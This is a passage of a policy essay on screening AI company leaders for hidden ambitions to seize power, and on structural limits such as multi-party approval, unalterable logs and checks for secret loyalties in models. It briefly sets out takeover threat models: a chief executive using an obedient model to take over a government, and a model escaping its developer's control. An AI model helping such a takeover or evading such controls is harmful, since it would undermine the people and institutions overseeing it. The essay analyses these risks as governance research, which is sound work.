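If half of the dangerous leaders the screen would have caught learned to pass it, the share of dangerous leaders it caught would fall to about 30%, and only 7% of the leaders it flagged would be dangerous. If dangerous leaders became as good at passing as harmless ones, the screen would flag 20% of each group, and a flagged leader would be no more likely to be dangerous than an unflagged one.

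A screen could even flag harmless leaders more often than dangerous ones, since a harmless founder who sees no need for coaching might admit that he enjoys being in control. If it flagged 10% of dangerous leaders and 20% of harmless ones, a flag would lower the chance that a leader was dangerous from 5% to 2.6%. A board that acted on the flags would favor the people it wanted to keep out, much as Yeltsin's circle may have done with its test of loyalty.

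Harmless people may also imitate dangerous ones. Medzihorsky and Lindberg point out that parties might pretend to be more anti-pluralist than they are when that appeals to voters. Founders are similarly tempted to overstate their ambitions, because investors like to hear that a company will dominate its market.

Keeping the test secret would slow candidates' efforts to learn how to pass it, but a leader who failed could not challenge the result. To contest a finding, a leader has to know something about how the examiners reached it, and later candidates can read that information too.

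### Evidence that is hard to fake

A screen would hold up better if it relied on evidence that costs a dangerous leader a lot to fake.

| Evidence | What it takes to fake it | Weakness even if nobody fakes it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | A speechwriter | Harmless and dangerous leaders make much the same ones |
| Personality questionnaires and interviews | Knowing which answers look good | The traits are only loosely related to wanting power |
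| Accounts from former colleagues | Charming, paying or frightening many people | Grudges, loyalty and hindsight |
| Records made before anyone was watching | Starting to pretend many years early | They survive by accident and are easy to quote selectively |
| Conduct when a rule bound the leader | Giving up something he wants | Such occasions are rare, and the stakes may have been low |

Public statements are the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect, but also the easiest to fake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, includes a mark for a strong "tone from the top". Anthropic got 50%. The supporting quotations came from the company's own policy, including its stated commitment to developing AI responsibly. The graders sensibly wanted more evidence of what leaders did from day to day, but a policy document is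 a poor source of such evidence.

Personality tests have attracted more interest. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose screening heads of government and chief executives for manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They acknowledge that intelligent people can pass existing questionnaires and interviews by lying, so they want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" measures, such as brain scans that show whether someone feels distress at another person's pain.

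Measures that are harder to fake are a long way from practical use. Supporters have suggested tracking how the pupils react to upsetting pictures, or recording the brain's electrical response to frightened faces, but the differences found so far are often small. These measures also tend to be noisier, so an ordinary questionnaire may predict one person's behavior better despite the faking.

Researchers would also have trouble finding the right people to calibrate a test on. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy comes from prisoners, who are often impulsive and failed to hide their crimes. Althaus and Baumann think callous people with good self-control are more dangerous and seldom diagnosed. They also suspect that historians notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, so hindsight may exaggerate even the link between these traits and past atrocities.

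Even a perfect test of malevolence would not be a test of concealed ambition. A kind and conscientious founder might want permanent control of advanced AI because he trusted nobody else with it, and he would pass. The test would also flag plenty of ruthless executives who want only money. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who guard against untrustworthy AI, reports that the malevolent traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism go with only a slightly higher risk that an employee will harm the organization from inside.

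The best argument for a trusted personality test is that it would help people act on suspicions they already have. Althaus and Baumann note that many people suspected Hitler, Stalin and Mao before they took power. But others could dismiss an accusation as slander, and the accuser risked reprisals. If everyone trusted the test, each doubter would know that the others had seen the same result, so in Kuran's terms, nobody would have to be the first to speak out. This depends on trust across party lines, which is scarce when a test threatens someone's own side.

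Former colleagues have seen a leader when he was not putting on an act, so their accounts are harder to fake. He may still have charmed or paid some of them, and the others will be less candid the more powerful he is. An examiner would do best to interview people who have left and no longer need anything from him, ask about specific incidents, and look for emails that confirm their accounts.

Records made before a leader came under scrutiny, such as the 2017 emails between OpenAI's founders, are even better evidence, because the leader cannot change them later.

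A leader's conduct under a rule is probably the best evidence when obeying it meant giving up something he badly wanted. If a board blocked a product launch and the chief executive accepted the decision, without replacing the directors afterwards, that is better evidence than anything he says. Some police forces run tests of this kind, secretly staging temptations that officers cannot tell from real ones. But nobody could stage the temptation of controlling the world's most capable AI, and resisting a small temptation is weak evidence that a leader would resist that one. Even Orbán's acceptance of defeat in a national election did not predict his later conduct.

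### Senior bankers and security clearances

Two procedures already screen people for positions of trust. In the United Kingdom, a bank's most senior managers must be "fit and proper". Saunders' *Will I pass the Fit and Proper test?*, a law firm's guide, explains that the bank must satisfy itself that its candidate meets this standard before applying to the regulators for approval. *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, lists the most important considerations as honesty, integrity and reputation, then competence, then financial soundness. A rejected candidate can take the case to an independent tribunal.

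The British test has had some embarrassing failures. In 2010 the regulator of the day approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank announced a £1.5 billion capital shortfall.

Jes Staley's case is more useful because it concerned honesty. Staley became chief executive of Barclays in 2015. In 2018 regulators fined him for trying to unmask an anonymous whistleblower but let him keep the job. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him for approving a misleading letter about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The evidence against him included emails the two men had exchanged years before Barclays hired him. The procedure gave him a fair hearing and eventually worked, but it took a decade, and Staley had already left the bank by then.

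The investigation for an American security clearance is much more intrusive. Althaus and Baumann describe interviews with former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbors, reviews of medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes a polygraph. A government agency makes the decision, and usually has to give its reasons and let the person respond. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges seldom reconsider whether someone deserved one.

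Investigators have nevertheless missed serious cases. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. The procedure has also ruled against people unfairly. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb had counted against him at the hearing. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and the US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

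Both procedures assess whether someone will serve an institution with authority over him, not whether he wants to rule. A founder who controls his company answers to no such institution. American presidents and members of Congress do not need a clearance because voters have chosen them. An AI founder is as independent as an elected politician but has not won an election, which is a fairly good argument for examining him in some way.

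### Objections to screening

In the example with a 5% base rate, dismissing everyone who failed the screen would remove about six harmless leaders for each dangerous one, and many would lose companies they had built. Althaus and Baumann also raise the concern that a personality test judges people for traits they cannot change rather than for what they have done. They answer that people accept intrusive checks when the stakes are high enough, as with security clearances.

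A flag that is wrong six times in seven is a reasonable basis for reading more documents and interviewing more people, though a weaker basis for dismissing a leader. Replacing him could still be rational, since a 14% risk is worse than a 5% one. But the person most eager to replace him may be a rival who arranged for the flag.

A government that copied the British test but left out the independent tribunal could remove the head of an AI company for refusing to cooperate. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. Security clearances are open to similar abuse. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to withdraw the clearances of a group of people that included Kamala Harris, whom he had just defeated, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued him. A president who wanted to seize power with AI could use the screen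 to remove a company leader who opposed him.

Screening could also make people careless. Suppose 5% of leaders are dangerous and ordinary oversight stops 80% of those, which leaves a 1% risk from any given leader. A leader who passes the screen has only a 2.5% chance of being dangerous. But if the board then relaxes and its oversight stops only half of dangerous leaders, the risk from him is 1.25%, which is higher than with no screening.

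### What current AI laws examine

Three American states have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, but none of these laws requires anyone to assess whether a leader is fit for the job.

| Law | Takes effect | What it covers about the people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Nothing about leaders, though it protects employees who report dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The names of large owners |
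| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The names of large owners, and the authority of the staff responsible for safety |

The laws deal with company practices. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the core of California's law, which lists ten subjects that a developer's published safety framework must cover. They include "internal governance practices", testing for dangerous capabilities, and protecting models from theft. New York and Illinois use nearly the same list.

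All three laws also define catastrophic risk by what a model does. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits it to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. If a chief executive used an obedient model to take over a government, the takeover might meet none of these conditions, because he would control the model throughout.

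New York comes closer to asking who is in charge. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but nobody judges whether those people are suitable. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own 50% or more. Its founder can hold most of the votes through special shares while owning far less than half of the company, so the list might leave him out, depending on how officials interpret an ownership "interest".

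Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026, goes furthest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three states to require independent annual audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the safety rules. An auditor could therefore report that the head of safety has no power to stop the chief executive, which would be useful to know whatever the chief executive's intentions.

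Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees who work on safety incidents, but it is less useful for reporting a leader's ambitions. An assistant who heard the leader discuss seizing power might not count as a safety employee, and wanting power is not illegal.

### Limits that hold whatever the leader wants

The main alternative to judging leaders is to limit what any of them can do. A company could require several people to approve any large use of computing power, keep logs that the chief executive cannot alter, and let outsiders check its models for secret loyalties. Althaus and Baumann themselves think many of the most promising political measures against dangerous leaders already exist, such as checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy.

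Limits have an important advantage over screening once leaders start to adapt. A dangerous leader can defeat a screen by imitating a harmless one, but a limit has worked if he has to keep up the imitation for as long as he is in office. Limits also apply to someone whose ambition forms years after he took the job, whom no early screen could have caught. Because everyone has to follow them, imposing them doesn't amount to accusing anyone.

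The drawback of these limits is that other people have to enforce them. Suppose a chief executive needs three officials to approve a dangerous order, and each has a 70% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 2.7%. If two of them follow the third, it rises to 30%, and it is higher still if the chief executive picked all three for their loyalty. Erdoğan weakened the Constitutional Court as a check on his power by enlarging it and changing who chose its judges, without having to abolish it.

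Some limits on leaders are weaker than they sound. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that required the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to share a decision to release a model with the board and the company's independent trust before going ahead. This gave the board and the trust a chance to object, but it did not require their consent.

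The enforcers also have to agree that someone has crossed a limit. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) divides defenders of democracy into "alarmists", who want drastic action early, "cautioners", who want more proof, and "strategic alarmists", who see the danger but prefer ordinary methods. In Turkey's 2010 referendum, some voters who distrusted the government still supported its constitutional package because they thought its defeat would make the government more authoritarian. Of 25 countries where democracy had eroded since 1990, only four had fully recovered when the paper was written, and only one of those recoveries had lasted more than five years.

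A company can reduce this kind of disagreement by deciding in advance what counts as a violation and who must act on it. For example, it could adopt a rule that if the chief executive switches off the logs, he loses access to the most capable models until the board has voted. The directors would not have to agree about his motives. But someone would still have to cut off his access, and that person would probably work for him.

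That problem gets harder as AI takes over more of the work. Limits that rely on employees refusing orders will weaken unless the AI systems are built to refuse improper orders. The people who train those systems will then need to be watched too.

Screening may therefore be more useful for choosing the people who enforce limits on a leader than for judging the leader. There are more directors, auditors and security staff than chief executives, so researchers could check whether a test predicts how they behave. Rejecting a good candidate for one of these jobs also does less harm than taking a founder's company away. The best evidence would be a record of having refused someone powerful despite having something to lose. But a chief executive who made the appointments himself could use the same record to keep such people out.
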